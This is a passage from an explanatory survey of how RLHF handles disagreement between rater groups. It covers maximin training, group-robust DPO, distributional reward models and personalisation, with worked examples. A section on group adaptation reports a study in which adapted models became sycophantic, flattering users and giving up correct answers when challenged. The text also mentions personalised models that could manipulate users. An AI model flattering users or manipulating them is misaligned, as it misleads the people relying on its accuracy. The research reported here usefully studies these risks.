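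The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices as the mix of raters changed.

| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time one group is twice the size of the other. At that ratio and above, the reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

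The team then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 judged that MaxMin-RLHF's answers suited the smaller group better 57% of the time, averaged over three pairs of groups. With a single reward model, the average was 45% for a 10:1 mix and 53% for equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal groups, so 53% is the fair comparison. A lead of about four points is weak evidence, because each test used only 50 prompts.

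Comparing rewards between groups is also harder than the formula suggests, because a Bradley–Terry reward model determines the differences between scores but not where zero lies. In the running example, A's scores favour X by 0.62 and B's favour Y by 1.39. If each group's less popular answer scores zero, the maximin policy produces X 69% of the time, but if each group's two scores average zero, it produces X 50% of the time. A developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before deciding which group is worst off. *MPO* (2025) also objects that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

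### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, so they don't need separate reward models. They calculate the DPO loss separately for each group and minimise the largest:

min over policies of max over groups g of L_g(policy).

They rewrite the maximum as a weighted sum, Σ α_g L_g, in which the weights α_g add up to 1 and an imaginary opponent chooses them to make the sum as large as possible. Training alternates between the opponent and the policy:

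1. Draw a comparison at random from the data, and note the rater's group g.
2. Calculate the current policy's loss on that comparison.
3. Multiply the group's weight α_g by exp(η × (N/N_g) × loss), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Update the policy on the comparison, multiplying the size of the update by α_g × N/N_g.

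Small groups come up less often in the first step, and the factor N/N_g compensates for this. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, η is 0.5, and their average losses are 0.9 and 0.5. The first group's weight rises to 55% after one average step and, if the losses don't change, to 88% after ten. As the policy improves for that group, its loss falls and the weights change more slowly.

In the running example, the worse-served group's loss is smallest when the policy treats X and Y as equally good, and so again produces each half the time. The weights therefore settle at the values that make X and Y tie, two-thirds for A and one-third for B, whether the pool is 80% A or 8% A. B's weight is below its 40% share of the population because a 40% weight would make A the worse-served group.

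The researchers compared their method with ordinary DPO and with fixed weights that count each group equally, using 300 artificial comparisons from two groups.

- When the groups differed only in size, the adaptive weights gave a lower worst-group loss than fixed weights, but the gap was small.
- When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, fixed weights did nothing, and adaptive weights still helped.
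- When the groups differed in both respects, the advantage over fixed weights was large.

This is what one would expect, since fixed weights correct for size but not for how hard a group is to satisfy.

They also tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small language model Gemma-2B. For each country, they trained the model to prefer the most popular answer to a question over a randomly chosen alternative. Compared with a non-robust version of the same training, the method lowered the worst country's loss and narrowed the gap between countries by giving more weight to two countries on which the model did badly even before preference training. The test didn't compare the method with fixed weights, and using only each country's most popular answer removed every minority view within a country.

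The researchers put the group's name in the prompt, so the model could learn a different answer for each group. This avoids conflicts between groups only if the deployed model knows which group a user belongs to, which limits how far the results apply to a model that serves everyone.

Second, a high loss doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. People in A disagree with one another more than people in B do, so even a perfect prediction of A's choices has a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for B. If the prompt names the group, the method will keep shifting weight to A long after the predictions for A can no longer improve. B's predicted support for X could be as high as 45%, instead of the true 20%, and B's loss would still be lower than A's. Careless raters cause the same problem, because random choices also raise a group's loss.

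Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but that abbreviation now usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a "group" of answers to the same prompt against one another. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses GRPO in this second sense, even though the paper is about fairness between groups of people. A developer who reports using GRPO has probably done nothing to protect small groups of people.

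### When the worst-served group is also small

Maximin training relies most heavily on the reward model of the worst-served group. If that group is small, its reward model may be the least accurate. Suppose 45% of B prefer X, but the pool contains only 20 people from B. In about a quarter of such pools, most of those 20 would prefer X. Both groups would then seem to favour X, and the maximin policy would always produce it, when it should produce it only half the time.

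Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the raters. They explain this with a known bound on the error of a group's reward model. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from that group, so it is about ten times as large for a group that supplies 1% of the data as it would be if the group supplied all of it.

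The proposed remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups care about many of the same things. The reward model first learns a small set of traits, such as correctness or brevity, from everybody's judgments. It then learns how much each group values each trait. A small group therefore has to provide only enough judgments to estimate how much it values each of those few traits.

The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems. One simulated group mostly wanted short solutions and the other mostly wanted step-by-step explanations, but both valued correct answers. The table shows how often each method's answers suited the minority better than answers from a model trained by maximin on the groups' true preferences.

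| Minority's share of raters | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% | 23% |

The paper's gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-percentage-point difference at a 5% minority share. Sharing helped when the minority was very small, but separate reward models did better once it reached 15%, perhaps because the shared traits obscured what was distinctive about the minority. MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which lack of data can't explain, so chance probably contributed to the largest gap. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share tested, by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

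Recruiting more people from the small group is safer than relying on shared traits. When a developer can't recruit more, relying on shared traits seems worth trying for groups below about 10%.

### Lower averages and very small groups

Ramesh and colleagues accept that maximin training may be too conservative and lower average performance. In the running example, the average score falls only from 53% to 50%, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose 99% of the population belongs to groups in which 90% of people prefer X, and the remaining 1% belongs to a group in which 90% prefer Y. Always producing X would satisfy 89% of people. Because of the 1% group, the maximin policy produces X and Y equally often, which satisfies only 50%.

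A group that dislikes everything can have even more influence. If its score stays between 10% and 20% whatever the model does, and every other group's score stays above 40%, the dissatisfied group always has the lowest score. The other groups' preferences then have no effect on training. People therefore have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction, and maximin training can provably be manipulated.

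One reply is to measure how far each group falls short of the best score it could get, and minimise the largest shortfall. A group that no model could please would then have little influence on the result. In the running example, the policy chosen this way produces X a third of the time and leaves both groups 20 points short of their best scores. This method doesn't help with the 1% group above, because that group has as much to gain as everyone else.

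For that case, Ramesh and colleagues suggest minimising a mixture,

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss,

where χ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer mixes the scores in the same way, with χ at 0.3 and no KL penalty. In the running example, the policy still produces X and Y equally often, because protecting A costs only three points on average. With the 1% group, the policy produces X every time, because protecting the group would cost 39 points. A moderate χ therefore protects a group when the cost to others is reasonable. Ramesh and colleagues leave the right value for each application as an open question, and it is as much a choice about fairness as the target shares were.

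### How the boundaries change the result

Splitting a group into two identical halves doesn't change a maximin policy, because the lowest score stays the same. This makes maximin harder to distort than equal weights per group. But separating people who disagree can change the policy. If the developer treats the whole population as one group, X has 47% support and the policy never produces it. If the developer counts A and B separately, X has a majority in A and the policy produces it half the time.

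A minority view therefore benefits only if it is the majority view in some group that the developer recognises. If 45% of A and 20% of B preferred X, 35% of the population would prefer it, but both groups would do best if the model always produced Y.

Inferring groups from the judgments could reveal such a view, but only if the method finds the right groups. Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but there were only two groups, they were clearly different, and the procedure was given the correct number in advance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The inferred groups scored 0.44 against the true ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

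Even so, training a separate reward model for each inferred group raised prediction accuracy from 47% to 68% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. All three true groups had 20 members, so the improvement came from separating conflicting tastes and is little evidence of how the method would work for small groups. The study also didn't use the reward models to train a policy.

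### Why one comparison per person isn't enough

Objectives that account for inequality require information about how preferences vary between people, which ordinary comparison data may not contain. Suppose raters split evenly on each of two prompts, and the model gives the first side's answer on both. The same half of the population may get the answer they don't want both times, or half of the people who don't get their preferred answer on the first prompt may get it on the second. The developer can tell these cases apart if each person judges both prompts, but not if each person judges only one.

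Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They describe each answer by a list of d numbers, φ, one for each feature, and each person by a list, θ, of how much that person values each feature. A person's utility from an answer is the sum of the products, θ·φ. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average θ, and therefore the answer with the highest average utility.

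But one comparison can't reveal the spread. Suppose half the population has preferences very close to θ and the other half has exactly the opposite. Every comparison then splits 50/50, whatever θ is. The data can't show whether people are divided over, say, humour or religion, so the developer can't tell which answers would please half the population and upset the rest.

The developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences from two comparisons per person. One comparison per person is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong or weak, for almost any definition of "strong". These results assume that utilities have the simple form above, that people are a random sample of the population, and that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features. Real prompts and answers satisfy the last condition only roughly.

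The researchers' bound on the number of people needed to estimate average utility and its basic spread grows roughly in proportion to d. Two comparisons per person can also reveal finer details, such as whether a few people are much worse off than the rest, but the bound then grows with at least the eleventh power of d. Language models describe text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so d is too large for this to be practical. A developer could realistically maximise average utility minus a penalty for its spread. Nash welfare can also be approximated from a few such summaries of the distribution, provided that nobody's utility is close to zero.

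If choices are noisy and the developer has only one pair of answers, the developer can't work out even the average utility of each answer. Suppose a third of raters prefer X by 4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and choose it 98% of the time, while the rest prefer Y by about 1 point and choose X 26% of the time. X gets half of the choices, although its average utility is 0.6 points higher than Y's. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the related difficulty that an even split may reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both.

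The limit is less serious when the developer knows each rater's group. Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person is then enough to determine each group's average utility, which is all maximin over those groups needs. An and Du report an argument by Chidambaram and co-authors that, when the groups are unknown, two-way comparisons can be insufficient without further structure. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that asking people to choose the best of three answers solves the problem under suitable conditions. They also suggest that the time a person takes to choose may show how strongly they feel.

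Most projects already collect many comparisons from each rater, but Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically leave out the identifiers that show which comparisons came from the same person. Keeping an anonymous number for each rater takes almost no effort. Without it, a developer who later wants to protect the people the model serves worst may have to collect the data again.

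## Modelling the spread of preferences instead of the average

Maximin training changes which group's average matters most, but each reward model it uses still gives an answer a single score. A distributional reward model gives each answer a range or set of scores, which shows the developer how much people disagree about it. In the running example, a standard reward model trained on the raw pool scores X 0.24 higher than Y. That gap would be the same if most people barely cared which answer they got or if 44% of people firmly objected to X.

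Researchers have modelled the spread of preferences by learning a mean and a variance for each answer's score, by learning probabilities for several score levels, and by training a set of complete reward functions.

### A range of scores for each answer

The idea comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly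 harms the students who need the money.

Suppose reading about the grant leaves 80% of customers one unit worse off and the other 20%, the low-income students, ten units better off. The average benefit is +1.2 units, but the grant loses four comparisons out of five. Reweighting alone wouldn't change the result even if low-income students made up 40% of the target population, because the grant would still lose by 60% to 40%.

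In the mean-and-variance version, each answer's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers X is then

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. The version with score levels fixes several evenly spaced scores and learns how likely each answer is to receive each one. The chance that X wins is the chance that it lands on a higher level than Y, plus half the chance of a tie. If Y always scores 1, while X scores 2 with probability 0.56 and 0 with probability 0.44, the model predicts the right vote and marks X as the divisive answer. More data won't make this spread disappear, because it represents differences between judgments and not a shortage of them.

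In an artificial test, a hidden coin toss changed the value of some answers and left the rest alone. The models learned wide ranges for the answers that the coin toss affected. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a summary for a whole dataset,

r² = (variance of the answers' mean scores) / (that variance + the average variance within an answer).

A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect. One test used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined value showed the conflict between the two sets of instructions, even though the model had no information about which set applied to each comparison.

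The team then tested whether the spread could help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They scored each answer by its average score or by its 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of its scores fall below. All the models in the table used the combined data.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
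| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the team used their average scores. The improvement came entirely from using the low quantile, which penalises an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another. This is encouraging for minorities, because an answer that a small group hates should also score poorly at the low quantile. But the two standards in this test were equally common, and a group that supplies 2% of the judgments would affect the predicted distribution much less.

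### Why comparisons don't determine the spread

The limits of comparison data, described in the previous section, also affect mean-and-variance models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The ranking of the answers also stays the same, but the size of a spread is therefore meaningless on its own.

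If raters see only two answers to a prompt, their comparisons can't show which answer opinions vary about, and this can change which one a cautious developer should choose. Suppose 56% of raters prefer X to Y. Any values for which (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) is about 0.15 fit that result. For example, X could have a mean of 0.15 and Y a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. If opinions vary only about Y, its 1% quantile is −2.33, so X is safer. If they vary only about X, its 1% quantile is −2.18, so Y is safer. Both descriptions fit the comparisons equally well, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other prompts.

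Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual answers. One records whether the answer clears a low bar and the other whether it clears a high one, which amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. Let the bars be τ₁ and τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the answer clears them. With z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), the spread and the mean are

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

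Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. An answer that clears the low bar 98% of the time and the high bar 2% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so nearly everyone finds it middling. If it clears them 69% and 31% of the time, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 1, because many people think the answer is good and just as many think it is bad.

The team trained Llama models on four datasets with several judgments per comparison. With a three-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, the standard reward model scored 71.7% on the RewardBench benchmark. Adding a variance without anchors gave 73.2%, and the anchored versions scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. The advantage was smaller on HelpSteer3, and on a second benchmark two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref did worse than the standard one. When the team used an anchored model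 to pick the best of several answers, a separate reward model rated the choices as better if the answers were scored by a low quantile.

These gains are weak evidence that the method measures disagreement between people, because the anchor labels contain none. They came from other AI models, which gave each answer one overall score that the team compared with the two bars. The standard models also lacked these labels, so the improvement may come partly from learning a stronger model's opinions. A developer who wants to represent people should ask the raters themselves to grade some answers as bad, normal or good. The team's models still beat nearly all the alternatives with only half of the anchor labels, so grading a fraction of the answers might be enough.

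### Sets of reward functions that match the vote

Instead of describing the shape of the spread, a developer can train several reward functions, each of which ranks answers consistently in its own way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such a set. Each reward function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer that answer. In the raw pool of the running example, 56% of raters prefer X, so the reward functions that score X higher must have 56% of the weight.

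Real sets will only approximate this. The team calls a set ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of [(total weight preferring X) − (share of raters preferring X)]² ≤ ε,

where the average covers all prompts and pairs of answers. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

The test uses only the votes on each pair, so the developer doesn't need to know who cast each vote or which group they belong to. This is an advantage over maximin methods, which need groups that somebody has defined or inferred. The developer does need to collect several judgments per comparison and record how they split, not just the majority's choice.

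Without rater identities, however, many different sets of reward functions fit the same votes. Suppose raters split evenly over emojis on some prompts and over swearing on others. One reward function could score both highly and another score both low, or one could score only emojis highly and the other only swearing. Both sets fit the votes, but they describe different people. A developer therefore shouldn't present one of the reward functions as the view of a particular group.

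### How many reward functions are enough

Giving every rater their own reward function would match the votes perfectly but would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues show that a much smaller set can come close. If we draw k raters at random and give each of their reward functions a weight of 1/k, the share of the draw that prefers X has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all raters who prefer X. This variance is never more than 1/(4k). The average squared error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible draw must do as well as the average. So 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error within ε. A typical error of ten percentage points requires at most 25 reward functions, whether the pool contains a thousand people or a million.

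This proves that a good small set exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, because nobody observes a rater's complete reward function. The paper also proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares.

A small set can also miss small minorities. If 2% of raters hold a view, a random draw of 25 has a 60% chance of containing nobody who holds it. Leaving them out adds an error of only two percentage points on the questions where they differ, so the set can pass the test easily. A developer who wants the model to represent such a view has to check for it separately.

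Halpern and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a well-calibrated set may contain a reward function with extreme views. They measure how often each reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and prove that a developer can remove the worst outliers with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is loose. If the typical error starts at one point and the developer removes reward functions that disagree with people more than about five times as often as the best possible one, the theorem guarantees only that the typical error will not exceed 26 points. Frequent disagreement is also a poor sign of extremism, because a reward function that represents a peaceful 10% minority will disagree with most people on every question where the minority and the majority differ.

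To build sets in practice, the team trained one reward model on the vote shares, then trained each further model on the errors that remained, up to a total of eight. They recalculated the weights after adding each model. They started from Llama-3-8B and used four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Judgments per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
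| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The judgments in PersonalLLM come from AI models, and those in the other datasets come from people. On all four datasets, sets of two to four reward models predicted the votes on new prompts better than any single reward function that just picks one answer. The gains levelled off at about six reward models. When the reward models in each set ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed substantially, so the models weren't copies of one another.

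The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the sets, because the single reward function it uses always sides with the majority. That function has an error of 44 points on X and Y, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would predict the 56% for that pair exactly. The Bradley–Terry model's weakness appears later, when policy training turns a small lead into near-certainty. The team didn't train policies from its reward models, so the experiments show that small sets can record disagreement, but not that a policy trained on them would express it.

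### Recorded disagreement still reflects the pool

All these models learn the spread of preferences among the raters. If group A makes up 80% of the raters, it also makes up 80% of that spread. A calibrated set trained on the raw pool divides its weight 56% to 44% in favour of X. The split becomes 47% to 53% only after reweighting.

| | Raw pool | Reweighted pool |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, lead of X over Y | 0.24 | −0.12 |
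| Calibrated set, weight on X | 56% | 47% |
| Frequency of X, policy trained on the standard model (β = 0.1) | 92% | 23% |
| Frequency of X, sampling from the calibrated set | 56% | 47% |

The last two rows show an advantage of keeping the disagreement. If each reward function has its own policy and the developer chooses among them at random according to their weights, a nine-point error in the pool remains a nine-point error in what users see. With a single policy, the same error becomes a 69-point gap. Modelling the spread therefore limits the damage from over-representation but does not correct it.

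To correct for a skewed pool, the developer can replace each raw vote share with a weighted one. This requires knowing each rater's group, even if the training method itself needs no group labels. Weighting the shares may not be enough when few people judge each pair. If four raters from the raw pool judge each comparison, about 41% of comparisons will have raters from only one group, and weights within those comparisons will have no effect. Weighting all comparisons equally would then give B about 33% of the influence instead of 40%, and the model's estimate of support for X would be 50%. Multiplying each comparison's loss by the total weight of its raters brings the estimate back to 47%.

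### Answers in proportion to first choices

A developer could also skip the set of reward functions and train one policy to give each answer as often as people rank it first. With two answers this is simple, because 47% support for X means X should appear 47% of the time. With three or more, pairwise votes aren't enough to work out how many people rank each answer first.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C. In one population, a third of people rank each answer first. In another, two-thirds rank A first, one-third rank C first, and nobody ranks B first. With suitable lower rankings, both populations produce the same result in every pairwise vote, so no method that uses only those results can be proportional for both.

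The votes do set a limit on each share. Anyone who ranks an answer first must prefer it to every alternative, so the share who do so can't exceed the answer's worst result in any pairwise vote. Writing this limit as u, Kim and colleagues give answer i the frequency

π(i) = u_i / (sum of all the limits).

For example, among the 23 voters from the first section, P beats Q by 12 votes to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8.

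| Answer | Worst pairwise result | Frequency under the policy | Actual first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28% | 35% |
| Q | 11 of 23 (48%) | 38% | 39% |
| R | 10 of 23 (43%) | 34% | 26% |

Ordinary reward-model training with hard optimisation would produce R almost every time, whereas the proportional policy gives all three answers a substantial share. The policy guarantees each answer at least 1 / (sum of the limits) of its proportional share. In this example, that minimum is 79% of the proportional share, and P gets exactly that. When there are only two answers, the limits add up to 1 and the policy is fully proportional.

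The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. If every pairwise vote is tied, the best a method can do is treat all M answers alike, but half of the population might rank one of them first. That answer would then get a share of 1/M instead of the proportional 1/2. So no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is 10% for 20 answers. Counting only first choices also ignores compromises that nearly everyone would accept as their second choice.

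Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Many voting theorists think a rule should always choose the Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, if there is one. In the target population Y is the Condorcet winner with 53%, so such a rule would never produce X, even though 47% prefer it. No rule can satisfy both principles. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each limit u by e^(κu), so that a larger κ favours the leading answer more strongly. X appears 47% of the time when κ is 0 and 33% when κ is 10, and its frequency falls towards zero as κ grows further.

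The method was tested on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. With standard training, people preferred the recommended film to a random one 78% of the time, but some films that people ranked first were never recommended. The proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its deserved share, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time, when random choice would score 50%. This large drop suggests that strict proportionality suits questions of value better than recommendations where the options clearly differ in quality.

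Results with the language model Qwen2.5-3B were less impressive. In a test with ten favourite colours and 1,000 simulated raters, the proportional version gave the worst-treated colour 9% of its deserved share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. Another test simulated two groups, of 80% and 20%, who wanted different kinds of answer. The table shows how much of its deserved share the worse-treated kind of answer received.

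| Groups | Proportional version | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren and PhD students | 14% | 13% |
| People who like friendly and unfriendly answers | 50% | 38% |

In theory, the figure should be 100% when there are only two kinds of answer. Part of the shortfall may come from measurement, because GPT-4.1 classified the answers. The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But it reproduces any skew in the pool, so with the raw votes in the running example it would produce X 56% of the time.

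### What to do with the spread

A developer who has a reliable estimate of how people's preferences differ must still decide how the model should answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling a policy according to its weight, showing several views or combining them, or choosing a policy that matches the user's stated preference.

Sampling keeps minority views visible across many conversations. It suits story writing or image generation, where variety is welcome. It works less well for an individual user, who may get opposite answers after asking the same question twice. In the running example, it also satisfies slightly fewer people on average than always answering with Y.

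Showing both X and Y serves everyone who wants to see their own view represented, but it makes the answer longer. It is also less sensitive to errors in the group shares, because a view only has to be common enough to be included. The shares still matter for views close to the threshold for inclusion. Suppose 40% of group B and nobody in group A hold a view. It has 8% support in the raw pool and 16% in the target population, so a model that shows every view with at least 10% support would leave it out unless the developer reweighted the pool.

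A developer who mainly wants to avoid offence can choose answers with a high value at a low quantile. The quantile determines how large a group must be to block an answer. At 1%, a very small group can block one, and the model may become bland. Suppose 80% of B and nobody in A strongly reject an answer. These people make up 16% of the raw pool and 32% of the target population, so at 25% they would block the answer only in the target population. A developer should ask raters directly how strongly they feel before letting any group block answers.

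Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than trying to mirror the population. They also note that wording that seems neutral can favour one side, and that a model that refuses too often stops being useful.

### Adapting the answer to the user

If the model has information about who is asking, it can give X to everyone in A and Y to everyone in B. This would satisfy 71% of the target population, compared with 53% if the model always produced Y. Adapting to each person could in principle satisfy everyone. A would no longer outvote B by having a larger share of the pool, but B's model would be less accurate because it would be trained on fewer judgments.

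Gârbacea argues on these grounds that developers should stop aggregating preferences wherever possible, and that doing so would serve people with unusual tastes better without making the service worse for anyone else. Some people need technical detail and others need a simple analogy, so an average of the two may suit neither group. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and similar tasks. However, the returning PRISM participants liked personalised models only marginally more than the pooled one.

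In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) develop methods that adapt to differences between users, because averaging over those differences gives inaccurate rewards and serves some subgroups badly. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) infer hidden types of rater and train a separate language model for each type. Inferring the types requires richer data than two-way comparisons, as the previous section explained, but even incomplete rankings of three or more answers are enough. For developers who need a single model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the separate models by minimising the largest shortfall of any type. This is the criterion that produced X a third of the time in the previous section.

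Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. Developers can store each user's or group's preferences in a small add-on to a shared model, and Gârbacea cites a system that runs thousands of these add-ons on one graphics processor. Developers can also give the model a description of the user's preferences at the start of a conversation, which requires no extra training.

The more serious objections are about harm to users. A model that learns what persuades someone could manipulate them, and one that always confirms their opinions could leave them with no reason to reconsider. It could also infer their politics or health from preferences that seem harmless. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but argues that aggregated models influence people too, by making them more alike. In one study Gârbacea cites, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions when their writers had used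 language models extensively. Halpern and colleagues see a small set of reward functions as a compromise, because it offers users a choice of views without tailoring one to each person.

### Side effects of adapting to groups

Adapting a model to a group is easier than adapting it to a person, but it can change the model in ways unrelated to the group's opinions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They adapted four language models to 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They did this separately with three methods: a short description of the group in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. This gave 156 adapted models. The training data came from Pew surveys, and the preferred reply always expressed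 the group's most common answer.

DPO brought the models closer to every group's opinions, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened on all five attributes. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans before DPO, and DPO roughly doubled that gap, although both groups had the same amount of training data. On questions where groups disagreed, DPO raised the rate at which a model chose its own group's most common answer from 29% to 41%. Naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30%.

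The researchers then gave the adapted models questions that contained no clue about the user's group. One test used Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had decided that they had. Adapting to Democrats made three of the four language models affirm the writers more warmly, while adapting to Republicans made all four do so less warmly. In another test, the user challenged correct answers by asking "Are you sure?" Models adapted to Democrats abandoned fewer correct answers than before, but models adapted to Republicans did not.

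Adaptation raised some measures of sycophancy and lowered others, and for three of the seven measures the pattern depended on the group. Averaging all seven can hide these changes. Nine of the 52 DPO models looked almost unchanged on average even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Zhao and colleagues caution that some of these changes may reflect the group's moral views rather than a tendency to please. For example, a model that has learned a group's opinions about family duty will judge a family quarrel differently. They also trained each adapted model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern. Even so, a developer who adapts a model to groups should test each version separately for flattery and for giving way under pressure.

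The study's training data also treated every answer except a group's most common one as wrong, which shows how easily group adaptation can erase minorities within groups. In the running example, a model adapted in this way would learn to always produce X for A and Y for B. It would fail the 35% of A who prefer Y and the 20% of B who prefer X, who together make up 29% of the target population. Letting users state or correct their own preferences would help these people more than dividing the population into smaller groups.

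Some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. Gârbacea would let models adapt their tone, length, format and level of expertise freely, but adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards such as user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties would not vary with the user. Gârbacea suggests setting these boundaries through an open process whose results people can contest. A developer who personalises everything else must still decide how much each group counts in setting the common rules.

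## Writing a constitution from groups of unequal size

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. The project selected principles by a rule meant to stop the largest group from deciding everything. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process and how a model trained on the selected principles behaved.

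### Recruiting people and collecting statements

The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The team could not balance the sample by race because it had to rely on the categories PureSpectrum tracked. The team also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or talked about it with family and friends, because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data. In March 2023 about two in five Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded a large group of people whom AI will still affect.

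Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Some set opposing aims for the AI, such as prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and protecting free speech even when the content was offensive.

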